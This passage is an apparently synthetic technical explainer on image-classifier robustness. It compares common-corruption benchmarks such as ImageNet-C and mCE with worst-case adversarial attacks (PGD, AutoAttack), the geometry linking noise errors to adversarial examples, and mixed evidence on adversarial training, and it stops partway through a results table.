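# Robustness to Common Image Corruptions and to Worst-Case Perturbations

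## What are corruption robustness and adversarial robustness, and how is each measured?

An image classifier is a program, today nearly always a neural network, that takes the pixel values of an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Researchers usually test it on images much like those it learned from, and a good classifier makes few mistakes on them. Two kinds of change to the images cause more mistakes. A common corruption is an ordinary degradation, such as blur, sensor noise, fog or heavy compression, that leaves the correct label unchanged and does not depend on the classifier. An adversarial perturbation is a change, often too faint for a person to notice, that someone has computed to make a particular classifier err.

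Both corruptions and adversarial attacks can greatly reduce a network's accuracy. Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021), in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*, trained an ordinary network on CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 × 32 colour images in ten classes. It labelled 95.1% of unaltered test images correctly, but only 74.6% of corrupted ones. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, by Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), a simple one-step attack reduced the accuracy of a small network that classified handwritten digits from 99.2% to 6.4%.

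Which kind of robustness matters depends on where the bad images come from. In winter, a vehicle's camera may have ice on its lens or produce noisy images in low light. Nobody chose these corruptions to fool the classifier, so the operator mostly wants to know how often it is right across the conditions the camera will meet. Mądry and colleagues list face recognition among the security-critical uses of classifiers. Someone who wants to pass as another person can try thousands of altered photographs on a copy of the model and submit only one that works. Good average accuracy over random alterations offers little protection against this. Many deployed systems have both problems. A border gate, for example, can have a dirty lens and also face travellers who try to fool it. Its operator has to measure both kinds of robustness, because a defence that improves one can leave the other unchanged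 or even make it worse.

### The two definitions

Let f be the classifier, and let (x, y) be an image and its correct label, drawn from the distribution of natural images. Let c be a corruption drawn from a distribution C that approximates how often each corruption occurs in the world, and let Δ be the set of perturbations an attacker may add.

| Corruption robustness | Adversarial robustness |
|---|---|
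| E over c of [ P( f(c(x)) = y ) ] | P( f(x + δ) = y for every δ in Δ ) |

The formula on the left is an average, and it comes from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. The one on the right is a worst case, and Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, define robust accuracy this way: an image counts as correct only if no allowed perturbation changes the answer. The attacker may choose a different δ for each image. (Hendrycks and Dietterich also write down a worst-case formula, but with the minimum outside the probability. Read literally, that would force the attacker to use one perturbation for all images, which is a much weaker attack.)

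A classifier that fails on one of 75 corrupted versions of a picture loses 1/75 of the credit for that picture, but it loses all the credit if it fails on even one of the practically endless perturbations in Δ.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness geometrically. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension per pixel value, and the error set contains all the points that the classifier gets wrong. Corruption robustness is the probability that a corrupted image lands outside the error set. Adversarial robustness at radius ε is the probability that a clean image lies farther than ε from the nearest point of that set.

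Both definitions assume that the change leaves the true label intact. This assumption is safe for small changes but fails when the limit is too large. As Mądry and colleagues point out, an attacker who may shift every pixel value by more than half of its range can turn any picture into a uniform grey square.

### CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C

No one knows the true distribution of corruptions in the world, so Hendrycks and Dietterich approximated it with 15 corruptions generated by algorithm, each at five levels of severity. They applied these to the validation images of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The resulting 75 altered copies of the validation set make up ImageNet-C. CIFAR-10-C is built the same way from the CIFAR-10 test images.

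| Group | Corruptions, with the causes that the benchmark imitates |
|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian noise (low light); shot noise (light arrives in discrete units); impulse noise (bit errors) |
| Blur | Defocus; frosted glass; motion (the camera moves quickly); zoom (the camera moves fast towards the object) |
| Weather | Snow; frost (ice on a lens or window); fog; brightness (changing daylight) |
| Digital | Contrast; elastic distortion of small regions; pixelation (enlarging a low-resolution image); JPEG compression |

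At the lowest severity a corruption is barely visible, and at the highest it ruins the image. Some corruptions also vary between images at the same severity. For example, each picture gets its own fog cloud. Under the benchmark's rules, a classifier should not train on the 15 corruptions, because the benchmark is meant to test how well it handles corruptions it has not seen. Hendrycks and Dietterich supply four others for tuning: speckle noise, Gaussian blur, spatter (rain or mud on the lens) and saturation. ImageNet-C's files are lightly compressed JPEGs, so a "Gaussian noise" image also has a little JPEG damage. Later work has found more serious problems with such test sets.

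There are two usual ways to turn the 75 results into one number. Write E(c, s) for the classifier's error rate on corruption c at severity s. Corruption accuracy is the plain average:

corruption accuracy = 1 − (1/75) × [ sum of E(c, s) over all 15 corruptions and 5 severities ]

The mean corruption error, or mCE, first divides by the errors of a baseline, because some corruptions are simply harder than others. The baseline is AlexNet, a convolutional network from 2012. With A(c, s) for AlexNet's error rate:

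CE(c) = [ E(c, 1) + … + E(c, 5) ] / [ A(c, 1) + … + A(c, 5) ]

mCE = average of CE(c) over the 15 corruptions

Suppose a classifier errs on 30, 40, 50, 60 and 70% of images at the five severities of some corruption, and AlexNet errs on 50, 60, 70, 80 and 90%. The errors sum to 250 and 350, so the classifier's corruption error is 250/350, or 71%. Lower is better, and AlexNet scores 100% by definition. Because of the division, one percentage point of error raises the score more on a corruption that AlexNet handled well than on one that it handled badly.

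In 2019 Hendrycks and Dietterich measured an mCE of 76.7% for ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer network, with corruption errors ranging from 57% on brightness to 89% on glass blur. Its error on clean images was 23.9%, against AlexNet's 43.5%, so its mCE might only reflect better accuracy overall. They therefore also computed a relative mCE, which subtracts each network's clean error before dividing, to compare how much each network's performance declines under corruption. ResNet-50 scored 105%, slightly worse than AlexNet, so years of progress on clean images had added almost no resistance to corruption itself. mCE can also improve much more than clean error does. ResNeXt-50, a related design, had a clean error only one point lower than ResNet-50's but an mCE 8.5 points lower.

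Kireev and colleagues note that relative mCE needs careful interpretation, because a classifier that gives every image the same label gets a perfect score of zero, as its accuracy never drops under corruption. They also note that there is no standard AlexNet for CIFAR-10, so mCE is not properly defined there. Papers therefore usually report accuracy on CIFAR-10-C, and often mCE on ImageNet-C. Lower mCE is better, unlike accuracy.

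### Norm balls and the usual radii

To measure adversarial robustness one has to say what the attacker may do. The most widely studied choice is an ℓp ball, the set of all perturbations δ whose ℓp norm is at most ε. Two norms account for most of the work:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value. An ℓ∞ ball is a cube: every value may move by up to ε, and all of them may do so at once.
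- The ℓ2 norm is ordinary Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. An ℓ2 ball is round, and an attacker can spend the whole budget on a few pixels or spread it thinly.

Image files usually store each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and classifiers rescale it to lie between 0 and 1, so ℓ∞ radii are often written as fractions of 255. By convention, the radii on CIFAR-10 are 8/255 for ℓ∞, about 3% of the range, and 0.5 for ℓ2. On ImageNet the usual ℓ∞ radius is 4/255. These radii are chosen so that the perturbation should not change the true label. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that robustness inside such a ball is necessary but not sufficient, since a slight rotation or shift in colour can lie far outside it and still look harmless to a person.

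### How PGD searches the ball

Checking every δ in the ball is infeasible, and computing robust accuracy exactly is NP-hard even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack and count the images that the network still classifies correctly. The basic attack is projected gradient descent (PGD), which needs full access to the network (a "white-box" attack). For one image with correct label y, PGD works as follows.

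1. Start from δ = 0 or from a random point inside the ball.
2. Compute the gradient of the classifier's loss with respect to the pixels. Training uses gradients to change the network's weights, but here the weights stay fixed, and the gradient gives the direction in which a change to the *picture* raises the loss fastest.
3. Take a step of size α that way. For ℓ∞ the attack uses only the sign of each entry of the gradient, so every pixel value moves by exactly α. For ℓ2 it rescales the gradient to length α.
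4. Project back into the allowed set. For ℓ∞ this means cutting every entry of δ back to between −ε and ε, and for ℓ2 it means shrinking δ if it has grown longer than ε. Pixel values must also stay between 0 and 1.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a fixed number of steps, then see whether the label has changed.

In one line, for ℓ∞:

δ ← Project( δ + α × sign( gradient of the loss at x + δ ) )

With one step of size ε, this becomes the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack that felled the digit classifier above.

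The outcome depends on how hard the attack tries. Mądry and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 network that they had trained to resist attacks, at radius 8/255. It kept 56.1% accuracy against FGSM, 50.0% against seven steps of PGD and 45.8% against twenty. The network was the same each time. An attack can only ever give an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an image that survives may simply need a better attack. (Certification methods work from the other side and prove lower bounds, often far too low ones.)

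### Why AutoAttack became the standard test

For several years, researchers would propose a defence and report high accuracy under PGD, only for someone else's attack to break it a few months later. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, traced much of this problem to two features of ordinary PGD.

One weakness of projected gradient descent (PGD) is its fixed step size, α. If α is poorly chosen, the search stalls, and taking more steps does not fix this. Auto-PGD instead starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If progress has slowed, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point found so far.

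The other is the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the classifier assigns to the correct label. When that probability is very close to 1, the gradient is so small that the computer rounds it to zero, which leaves PGD without a direction to move in. A defence can cause this by multiplying its raw output scores by a large constant, which changes none of its decisions. Croce and Hein therefore added a second loss, the difference of logits ratio. It divides the gap between the correct label's score and the best wrong score by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, so any constant factor cancels. One CIFAR-10 defence in their tests had 81.3% clean accuracy. Its accuracy was 79.7% under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy and 40.2% under the full set of attacks.

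That full set, AutoAttack, consists of Auto-PGD with each of the two losses; FAB, which looks for the *shortest* perturbation that causes an error; and Square Attack, a "black-box" attack that tries random square-shaped changes, guided by the model's output scores rather than its gradients. An image counts as broken if any of the four attacks makes the model misclassify it. The variety matters because different attacks break different images. Against another defence, FAB had no effect, Square Attack cut accuracy to 20.4%, and the four together cut it to 18.5%.

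Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack with the same settings on 49 published models without random components. For 48 of them, the measured robust accuracy was lower than the original paper had reported, and for 13 the drop was more than ten percentage points. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defences, then adopted AutoAttack as its test, largely because it needs no tuning and every paper that uses it runs the same attack.

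An AutoAttack score remains an upper bound on a model's robust accuracy. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test", and RobustBench lists beside each score the lowest accuracy that any other attack has achieved. For the top CIFAR-10 entry in 2021 those figures were 66.58% and 66.56%, so other attacks barely improved on AutoAttack for models of that kind. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) goes further and uses a search procedure to assemble the ensemble from AutoAttack's own components. RobustBench excludes classifiers that have zero gradients, use randomness or run an optimisation loop while they classify, because these features can make standard attacks fail without making a model much safer. For such defences, an AutoAttack score means little until somebody has also tried an adaptive attack, which is designed against that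 specific defence.

### Training against the worst case

PGD is also the engine of the main defence. Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss L small on the training images. Adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues formulate it, looks for weights that make the loss small after an attacker has done its worst to each image:

minimise over θ: E over (x, y) of [ maximum over δ in Δ of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

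The maximum inside the brackets is the attack, and the minimisation outside is the training. In practice, each training step runs PGD against the current network on a batch of images, then updates the weights as though the perturbed images were the training data. Theory supports this method only for smooth functions and exact maxima. Neither condition holds for neural networks, but the adversarial loss did fall steadily in the experiments.

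For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a network on images perturbed by seven PGD steps of size 2/255 within a radius of 8/255. It reached 87.3% accuracy on clean images, compared with 95.2% for the same architecture with ordinary training. Small networks trained against a strong attack sometimes learned only to give every image the same label.

The radius ε in this objective is a free choice. Training with a radius far below the standard 8/255 can raise accuracy on blurred or noisy pictures, but the resulting model may do poorly under AutoAttack at 8/255. A gain on CIFAR-10-C from adversarial training is therefore not evidence of robustness to attacks at 8/255, which must be measured separately.

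### How large the two kinds of change are

A CIFAR-10 image has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. An ℓ∞ attack with radius 8/255 can therefore produce a change with an ℓ2 length of at most 8/255 × √3,072, or about 1.74, which it reaches when it moves every value by the full 8/255. Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 0.1 has a typical ℓ2 length of σ × √3,072, or about 5.54, which Ford and colleagues also give. The same calculations work for ImageNet images at 224 × 224 pixels.

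| ℓ2 length of the change | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ attack at the usual radius | at most 1.74 | at most 6.1 |
| ℓ2 attack (0.5; on ImageNet, Croce and Hein used 3) | at most 0.5 | at most 3 |
| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.1 | about 5.5 | about 39 |

Noise of this strength is more than three times as long as the longest ℓ∞ attack on CIFAR-10, and eleven times as long as an ℓ2 attack. It also moves about three quarters of the pixel values by more than the ℓ∞ limit of 8/255. Other corruptions change the image less in ℓ2 distance. Kireev and colleagues found that the ℓ2 distances in CIFAR-10-C are roughly ten times the radius of 0.1 they used for ℓ2 adversarial training. A typical corruption therefore has a length of around 1, which is more than the standard ℓ2 radius but less than the length of the longest ℓ∞ attack.

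A typical corruption therefore falls between the two standard attacks in size, and strong noise is much larger than both. Yet an ordinary classifier gets most corrupted CIFAR-10 images right, because corruptions are not chosen to fool it. Gaussian noise points in a random direction in 3,072-dimensional space, so hardly any of its length falls along the few directions that would change the classifier's answer. An attack at the usual radius is much smaller than noise at σ = 0.1, but it follows the gradient and changes the image in directions that increase the loss.

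## Do errors under random noise imply nearby adversarial examples?

Suppose a classifier labels an image correctly but errs on one in a hundred noisy copies of it. Those copies lie far from the original. Ford and colleagues argued in 2019 that such errors are closely connected to adversarial examples, because a classifier that errs on distant noisy copies should also err on images much nearer the original. For a linear classifier, the error rate under noise exactly determines the distance to the nearest error. A theorem guarantees something similar for noisy images, whatever the classifier. For clean images and real networks, the evidence comes from measurements.

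### The half-space formula

A linear classifier with two labels separates them with a flat boundary. For a correctly classified image x₀, the error set is the half-space on the far side of that boundary. Let d be the ℓ2 distance from x₀ to the boundary, and let σ be the standard deviation of Gaussian noise added to every pixel value.

Only the part of the noise perpendicular to the boundary matters, because movement parallel to the boundary never crosses it. Gaussian noise has the same spread in every direction, so this perpendicular part is a normal variable with standard deviation σ. The classifier errs when it exceeds d. Write Φ(t) for the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. The error rate under noise is then

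μ = Φ(−d/σ)

and solving for the distance gives

d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

For σ = 0.1 and an error rate of 1%, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is about −2.33, so the nearest error is about 0.23 away. A typical noisy CIFAR-10 image is 5.5 away, about 24 times as far.

The formula does not include the number of dimensions, n, but n determines the typical length of the noise, σ√n. In three dimensions, the same noise would have a typical length of only about 0.17, and the nearest error would be farther away than a typical noisy point.

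The formula also works in reverse, and shows how rarely a robust linear classifier may err under noise:

| Distance to the nearest error | Error rate under noise, σ = 0.1 |
|---|---|
| 0.23 | 1% |
| 0.31 | 0.1% |
| 0.5 (the usual ℓ2 radius on CIFAR-10) | about 3 in 10 million |
| 1 | Φ(−10), about 10⁻²³ |

Real networks come nowhere near the lower rows. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network on noise of σ = 0.15, and it labelled only 77.5% of test images correctly under the same noise. Another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, had an error rate of at least 0.1% on about 40% of test images. If its boundaries were flat, each of those images would have an error within 0.31, well inside the usual radius. (Randomized smoothing, a defence that adds noise at test time, uses a similar formula to prove that no error lies within a given distance.)

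### How far a random direction has to go

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016) studied an earlier version of this idea in *Robustness of classifiers*. They asked how far an image must move in a random direction before the classifier's label changes. For a linear classifier with n input dimensions, this distance is roughly √n times the distance to the nearest error, since a unit step in a random direction moves the image only about 1/√n of a unit towards the boundary. The factor √n is about 55 on CIFAR-10 and nearly 400 on ImageNet.

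This agrees with the worked example. With an error at a distance of 0.23, noise in a typical random direction would need a length of about 13 to reach the boundary. Noise of length 5.5 reaches it only in the 1% of directions that point most directly towards it.

Fawzi and colleagues also studied an attacker who searches for the worst perturbation within a random m-dimensional subspace of the n-dimensional input space. The smallest perturbation that changes the classification is then about √(n/m) times as long as the unrestricted minimum. An attacker confined to 1% of the dimensions therefore needs a perturbation only about ten times as long as the minimum, which may still be hard to see.

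They proved that the same scaling holds for curved boundaries, as long as the boundary between each pair of classes bends gently enough. They tested this on four networks, one for MNIST (handwritten digits), one for CIFAR-10 and two for ImageNet, using 1,000 images for each. For subspaces with 1% to 100% of the dimensions, the average measured length was between 1.00 and 1.10 times the predicted length. In two-dimensional slices through the image space, the boundaries were also nearly flat, except where several classes meet.

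### Testing the formula on clean images

Ford and colleagues tested the half-space formula more directly. For each test image, they found the noise level σ at which the network erred on 1% of noisy copies, then used PGD to find the distance d from the clean image to the nearest error. For a linear classifier, d would equal 2.33σ for every image.

They did this for three CIFAR-10 networks: one trained normally, one trained with Gaussian augmentation, and one adversarially trained by Mądry and colleagues. On ImageNet they used two versions of Inception v3, a convolutional network, one trained with Gaussian augmentation and one without. No robust adversarially trained ImageNet model was public at the time.

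Most images fell close to the line. Adversarial examples were therefore about as near as one would expect from a linear classifier with the same noise error, and explaining them did not require an unusually shaped boundary. Gaussian augmentation and adversarial training both increased the noise level that the networks tolerated and the distance to the nearest error. Gaussian augmentation improved noise tolerance more, while adversarial training increased the distance more. The adversarially trained network deviated most from the line. Its errors were farther away than the formula predicts, so its noise tolerance alone would have understated its adversarial robustness.

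PGD can miss the nearest error, and in this test it searched only up to a distance of 1, so the measured distances are estimates. Predicted and measured distances also agree less closely for single images. With noise of σ = 0.08, the network labeled one ImageNet picture of a panda "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. The formula predicts a poodle error at a distance of 0.246, and PGD found one at 0.189. But an attack that allowed any wrong label found an error at 0.024, which the network labeled "indri".

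That example shows why it matters that real classifiers have many labels. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, extended the formula to this case. Each rival class i has its own flat boundary, at distance dᵢ, and the classifier keeps its answer if the noise crosses none of them. One cannot simply add up the crossing probabilities, because some noise crosses two boundaries at once. With C classes, the exact result is

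P(same label) = Φ_R( d₁/σ, …, d₍C−1₎/σ )

where Φ_R is the distribution function of several correlated normal variables, and each correlation is the cosine of the angle between two boundaries' perpendiculars.

For ten classes, the correction is small. If the total error rate is 1% at σ = 0.1, the nearest error is at a distance of 0.23 when all the errors fall in one wrong class, and at most 0.31 when they are spread over all nine.

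Han and colleagues apply the formula to neural networks by replacing each boundary with a flat approximation near the image. For boundaries with a simple quadratic curve, they prove that the error of this approximation grows with the noise level and the curvature. The formula is therefore most reliable for weak noise and flat boundaries. *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* (2024) reports that robustly trained ImageNet models are closer to linear around an image than ordinary ones, with deviations about a hundred times smaller. This is compatible with the adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network's departure from the line, because a boundary can still curve over the much longer distances that noise covers even if the network is close to linear near the image.

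### What the isoperimetric inequality proves

The theorem behind the argument is a relative of an old geometry problem: which shape encloses a given area with the shortest fence? (A circle does.) The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, which dates from the 1970s, replaces area with probability. Draw noisy copies x of an image x₀, and let E be any measurable set that contains a share μ of them. Then, for any distance ε,

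P( distance from x to E ≤ ε ) ≥ Φ( Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ )

with equality when E is a half-space. If μ is below one half, setting ε = −σΦ⁻¹(μ) makes the right-hand side equal to Φ(0), which is one half. At least half of the noisy copies therefore lie within −σΦ⁻¹(μ) of an error. In other words:

median distance from a noisy copy to the nearest error ≤ −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

This is the same expression as before, but here it is an upper bound for every classifier, however curved its boundary. With σ = 0.1 and μ = 1%, the median noisy copy lies at most 0.23 from an error, and at least 99.6% of the copies lie within 0.5 of an error.

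The theorem limits the distance from the *noisy* image to the nearest error, but not the distance from the clean image. Mathematically, a CIFAR-10 classifier could be right everywhere within 5.7 of the clean image x₀ and wrong everywhere beyond, though nobody has built one like this. Noise of σ = 0.1 nearly always has a length between 5.3 and 5.8, and about 1% of the noisy copies would land beyond 5.7 and be misclassified. Most of the others would be just within 5.7 and so very close to an error, as the theorem requires. The clean image would still be 5.7 away from any error.

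Ford and colleagues also compared their five networks with this bound by running PGD from 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, and found all five close to it. A defence could therefore move noisy images only slightly farther from the error set unless it also reduced mistakes under noise. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 reduced these mistakes, which accounted for most of its gain on noisy images.

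Other researchers have looked for a similar theorem about clean images. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) contains one for synthetic data on a high-dimensional sphere, where even a small test error rate means that the average point lies close to a misclassified one. *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) and *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* (2018) use the Gaussian inequality to derive limits on robustness for other idealised distributions. Real photographs may not follow any of these distributions.

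Later measurements suggest that this effect is weak on real images. *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019) reports a large gap, in most settings, between the best robust models and the limit that the geometry imposes. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) widens that gap. For the same rate of ordinary errors on CIFAR-10, the earlier method's best arrangement of errors left 18.1% of images misclassified or within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 of an error, while the new method found an arrangement that left only 6.3%. The paper concludes that the geometry is "not an important factor" in the vulnerability of existing classifiers, but it does not show that training can produce a network with such an arrangement of errors. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) adds that these estimates ignore the labels, and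 so may not give a realistic limit.

Other theories of adversarial examples do not start from test error. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) generalises a limit on robustness that depends on how far apart the classes' distributions are and applies even to a classifier with no ordinary errors. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, answers "likely not by itself" to the question of whether high-dimensional geometry explains the adversarial examples seen in practice.

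### Why low noise error is weak evidence of safety

A classifier that makes visible mistakes under random noise probably has adversarial examples nearby. Few mistakes are much weaker evidence that there are no adversarial examples. A test with 10,000 noisy copies of an image cannot distinguish an error rate of one in ten million from zero, but at σ = 0.1 a linear classifier with that rate would have its nearest error at a distance of about 0.52 from the image.

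Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, press this objection. They consider an image at distance d from a flat boundary and draw random perturbations from a ball of radius r. The chance that one of them crosses the boundary is at most

½ × (1 − d²/r²)^(n/2)

For CIFAR-10, with n = 3,072, this comes to about 3 × 10⁻²⁸ when the noise is five times as long as the shortest attack, and about 10⁻⁷ when it is ten times as long. They conclude that random sampling is an extremely inefficient way to find adversarial examples, and that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

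This result rests on the same geometry as that of Ford and colleagues, although the two seem to contradict each other. In the 1% example, the noise is 24 times as long as the shortest attack, and the bound is 3.5%, above the true rate of 1%. The exponential decline appears when the length of the noise stays fixed while the dimension grows. Ford and colleagues instead fix σ for each pixel value, so their noise becomes longer as the dimension grows and the error rate does not fall. Testing with strong noise can therefore reveal nearby errors that testing with moderate noise would almost always miss.

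Sutton and colleagues also trained networks to separate pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, and a simple gradient attack fooled them on about 90% of test images. They then tried 2,000 random perturbations on each vulnerable image. At least one succeeded on 0.2% of these images when the noise could be up to twice as long as the attack's perturbation, on 2.6% at up to five times, and on 41% at up to ten times. (These are medians over the pairs of classes.) For a standard ImageNet ResNet-50, noise up to ten times as long succeeded on only 2.5% of vulnerable images.

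These results confirm that moderate noise misses most adversarial weaknesses. But 41% is far more than the flat-boundary theory predicts, since 2,000 attempts, each with a one in ten million chance of success, should succeed on at most 0.02% of images. Either the simple attack often missed closer errors, or the boundaries curve in around the images. The half-space picture is therefore only a rough approximation for these networks.

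*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) proves a related result for a simpler problem, predicting a number from Gaussian inputs with a linear model. As the dimension grows, the performance lost by resisting all but a fixed fraction of random perturbations disappears, but the performance lost by resisting every perturbation does not. Here too, performing well under almost all noise is much easier than performing well in the worst case.

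### Blur, fog and the MNIST exception

The isoperimetric inequality concerns Gaussian noise, which spreads probability in every direction around an image. A given blur instead moves the image to one particular point, and the theorem can't be used to infer from a classifier's error there how near other errors are. Fog changes large areas of the image together, so its directions are also far from random. Han and colleagues show that in high dimensions the linear formula also works for many kinds of non-Gaussian noise, provided the noise affects each pixel value independently. A few corruptions in the benchmarks are roughly of this type, but many are not. In tests by Ford and colleagues, adversarial training even lowered accuracy on fog and contrast.

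Even under Gaussian noise, the link between the two kinds of robustness can break. Ford and colleagues examined the adversarially trained MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, which resists small ℓ∞ perturbations well. Under most kinds of random change it did worse than an ordinary network:

| Test images | Ordinary network | Adversarially trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 99.2% | 98.4% |
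| Gaussian noise, σ = 0.3 | 96.9% | 78.2% |
| Pepper noise, at a rate of 0.2 | 81.4% | 27.5% |
| Gaussian noise limited to the 100 main directions of variation in the data | 63.3% | 47.1% |
| Random smooth shifts of the pixels | 89.5% | 93.2% |

The network appears to have learned to apply a threshold that turns every pixel fully black or fully white. Most MNIST pixels are already nearly black or nearly white, so a small change to each pixel then has no effect. Larger changes can still flip pixels. With a threshold at 0.5, Gaussian noise of σ = 0.3 would flip about 5% of black or white pixels. Thresholding is also highly nonlinear, so there is no reason to expect the half-space formula to hold. Ford and colleagues took this as a warning that a defence can overfit to one ℓp norm. Thresholding would destroy much of the picture in a colour photograph, which has many intermediate values.

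### Noise as a check on defences

Despite these limits, Ford and colleagues proposed accuracy under noise as a test for new defences that takes little compute. Many defences of the time stopped PGD only by hiding the gradients it follows. A noise test uses no gradients, so hiding them cannot affect the result. If a defence moves errors farther from the images, the half-space formula predicts that accuracy under noise will rise.

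Ford and colleagues ran the test on several published ImageNet defences that other researchers had already broken. Most of these altered the image before classification, by reducing the number of colour levels, compressing it as a JPEG, moving or smoothing pixels, removing noise with a trained network, or randomly resizing and padding it. None improved accuracy under Gaussian noise, whereas training a model on noise clearly did. Ford and colleagues think the defences' inventors could have discovered the problem with this simple check.

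The check can be wrong in both directions. The MNIST network would fail it even though it resists small ℓ∞ changes. A network trained on Gaussian noise passes easily, but in the same study this training improved robustness to attacks less than adversarial training did. Failing the check is therefore a good reason to suspect hidden gradients, but the robust accuracy of a network that passes still has to be measured with strong attacks.

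## Does adversarial training help or hurt on common corruptions?

Published results conflict. Ford and colleagues (2019) found that an adversarially trained network was more accurate than an ordinary one on CIFAR-10-C. Rusak, Schott and colleagues (*A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, 2020) found that adversarial training lowered accuracy on ImageNet-C by about ten percentage points. Laugros, Caplier and Ospici (*Are Adversarial Robustness and Common Perturbation Robustness Independent Attributes?*, 2019) found no change on average and concluded that the two kinds of robustness are independent.

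Kireev and colleagues (2021) chose the training radius with corruptions in mind, which none of the other studies did. With a radius far below the usual one, they got a clear gain on CIFAR-10-C and a very small one on ImageNet photographs. The radius explains much of the disagreement over whether adversarial training helps, but the answer also depends on how one averages over the corruptions.

### A gain on CIFAR-10-C and a loss on ImageNet-C

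Ford and colleagues tested the public CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had adversarially trained at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255. Its average accuracy on corrupted images was 80.9%, compared with 76.3% for an ordinary network. Its accuracy on clean images was lower, about 87% compared with 95%. Corruption therefore lowered its accuracy by about 6 points, compared with about 19 for the ordinary network.

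The gain came from a few corruptions. Accuracy on glass blur rose from 51.1% to 80.2%, and accuracy on the three kinds of noise in the test rose by 15 to 24 points. On the other eleven corruptions the adversarially trained network was 1.5 points worse on average, mainly because of fog (down from 90.4% to 72.7%) and contrast (down from 92.2% to 77.0%). The damage grew with severity. On the mildest loss of contrast its accuracy was 8 points lower than the ordinary network's, and on the strongest it was 30 points lower. (The list of corruptions also differed slightly from the usual 15, with speckle noise and Gaussian blur in place of Gaussian noise and frost.)

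Rusak and colleagues used ImageNet-C to compare each of two adversarially trained networks with an ordinary network of the same depth. Other groups had published the adversarially trained networks, a ResNet-50 and a ResNet-152 with an additional denoising layer.

| Accuracy on ImageNet-C | ResNet-50, ordinary | ResNet-50, adversarial | ResNet-152, ordinary | ResNet-152, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
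| All 15 corruptions | 39.2% | 29.1% | 45.0% | 35.0% |
| Without the three noises | 42.3% | 32.0% | 47.9% | 35.9% |
| Fog | 45.8% | 5.8% | 49.1% | 4.6% |
| Contrast | 39.1% | 7.8% | 42.8% | 9.3% |
| Defocus blur | 38.7% | 21.4% | 45.1% | 22.1% |
| Gaussian noise | 29.3% | 20.5% | 35.7% | 35.2% |
| JPEG compression | 53.4% | 56.3% | 60.5% | 58.0% |
| Pixelation | 44.8% | 53.4% | 50.5% | 54.1% |

Fog and contrast account for about half of each loss, but accuracy on the other thirteen corruptions still fell by about six points on average. Accuracy did not improve even on Gaussian noise, where adversarial training had helped so much on CIFAR-10.

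In a separate test by Rusak and colleagues, the ordinary ResNet-50 labelled 75.2% of clean images correctly and the adversarially trained one only 60.5%. The adversarially trained network was therefore about 15 points less accurate on clean images, compared with about 10 points less accurate on corrupted ones. Its lower clean accuracy does not explain the whole loss on corrupted images, because its accuracy on them was 48% of its clean accuracy, compared with 52% for the ordinary network.

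Hendrycks and Dietterich had earlier reported that adversarial logit pairing, which trains a network to give similar scores to an image and its attacked copy, improved accuracy on corrupted versions of small ImageNet pictures. As Rusak and colleagues point out, other researchers later found that this method does not make networks more robust to attacks, so the improvement is not evidence that adversarial robustness helps on corruptions.

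### Does an unchanged average mean independence?

Laugros and colleagues designed their own test because they thought ImageNet-C had too many types of noise and blur and lacked other common changes, such as rotation and occlusion. They trained a ResNet-18 to sort ImageNet photographs into five broad classes (birds, dogs, insects, primates and fish), with 10,000 images per class.

To avoid counting the same weakness several times, they checked which perturbations overlap. A network trained on any one of three kinds of noise also resisted the other two, and the same was true of four kinds of blur. They therefore kept one noise and one blur. They dropped JPEG compression because the ordinary network kept more than 97% of its accuracy on compressed images. Ten perturbations remained. For each one they computed a ratio:

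robustness score = accuracy on perturbed images / accuracy on clean images

They then trained four networks, each with a different attack: FGSM, PGD, and a version of each that pushes the image towards the class to which the network assigns the lowest probability. The radius varied at random between 0.01 and 0.1 for pixel values from −1 to 1, or about 1.3/255 to 12.8/255 on the usual scale from 0 to 1. The network trained with PGD scored as follows.

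| Perturbation | Ordinary network | Trained with PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Defocus blur | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| Periodic interference | 0.81 | 0.88 |
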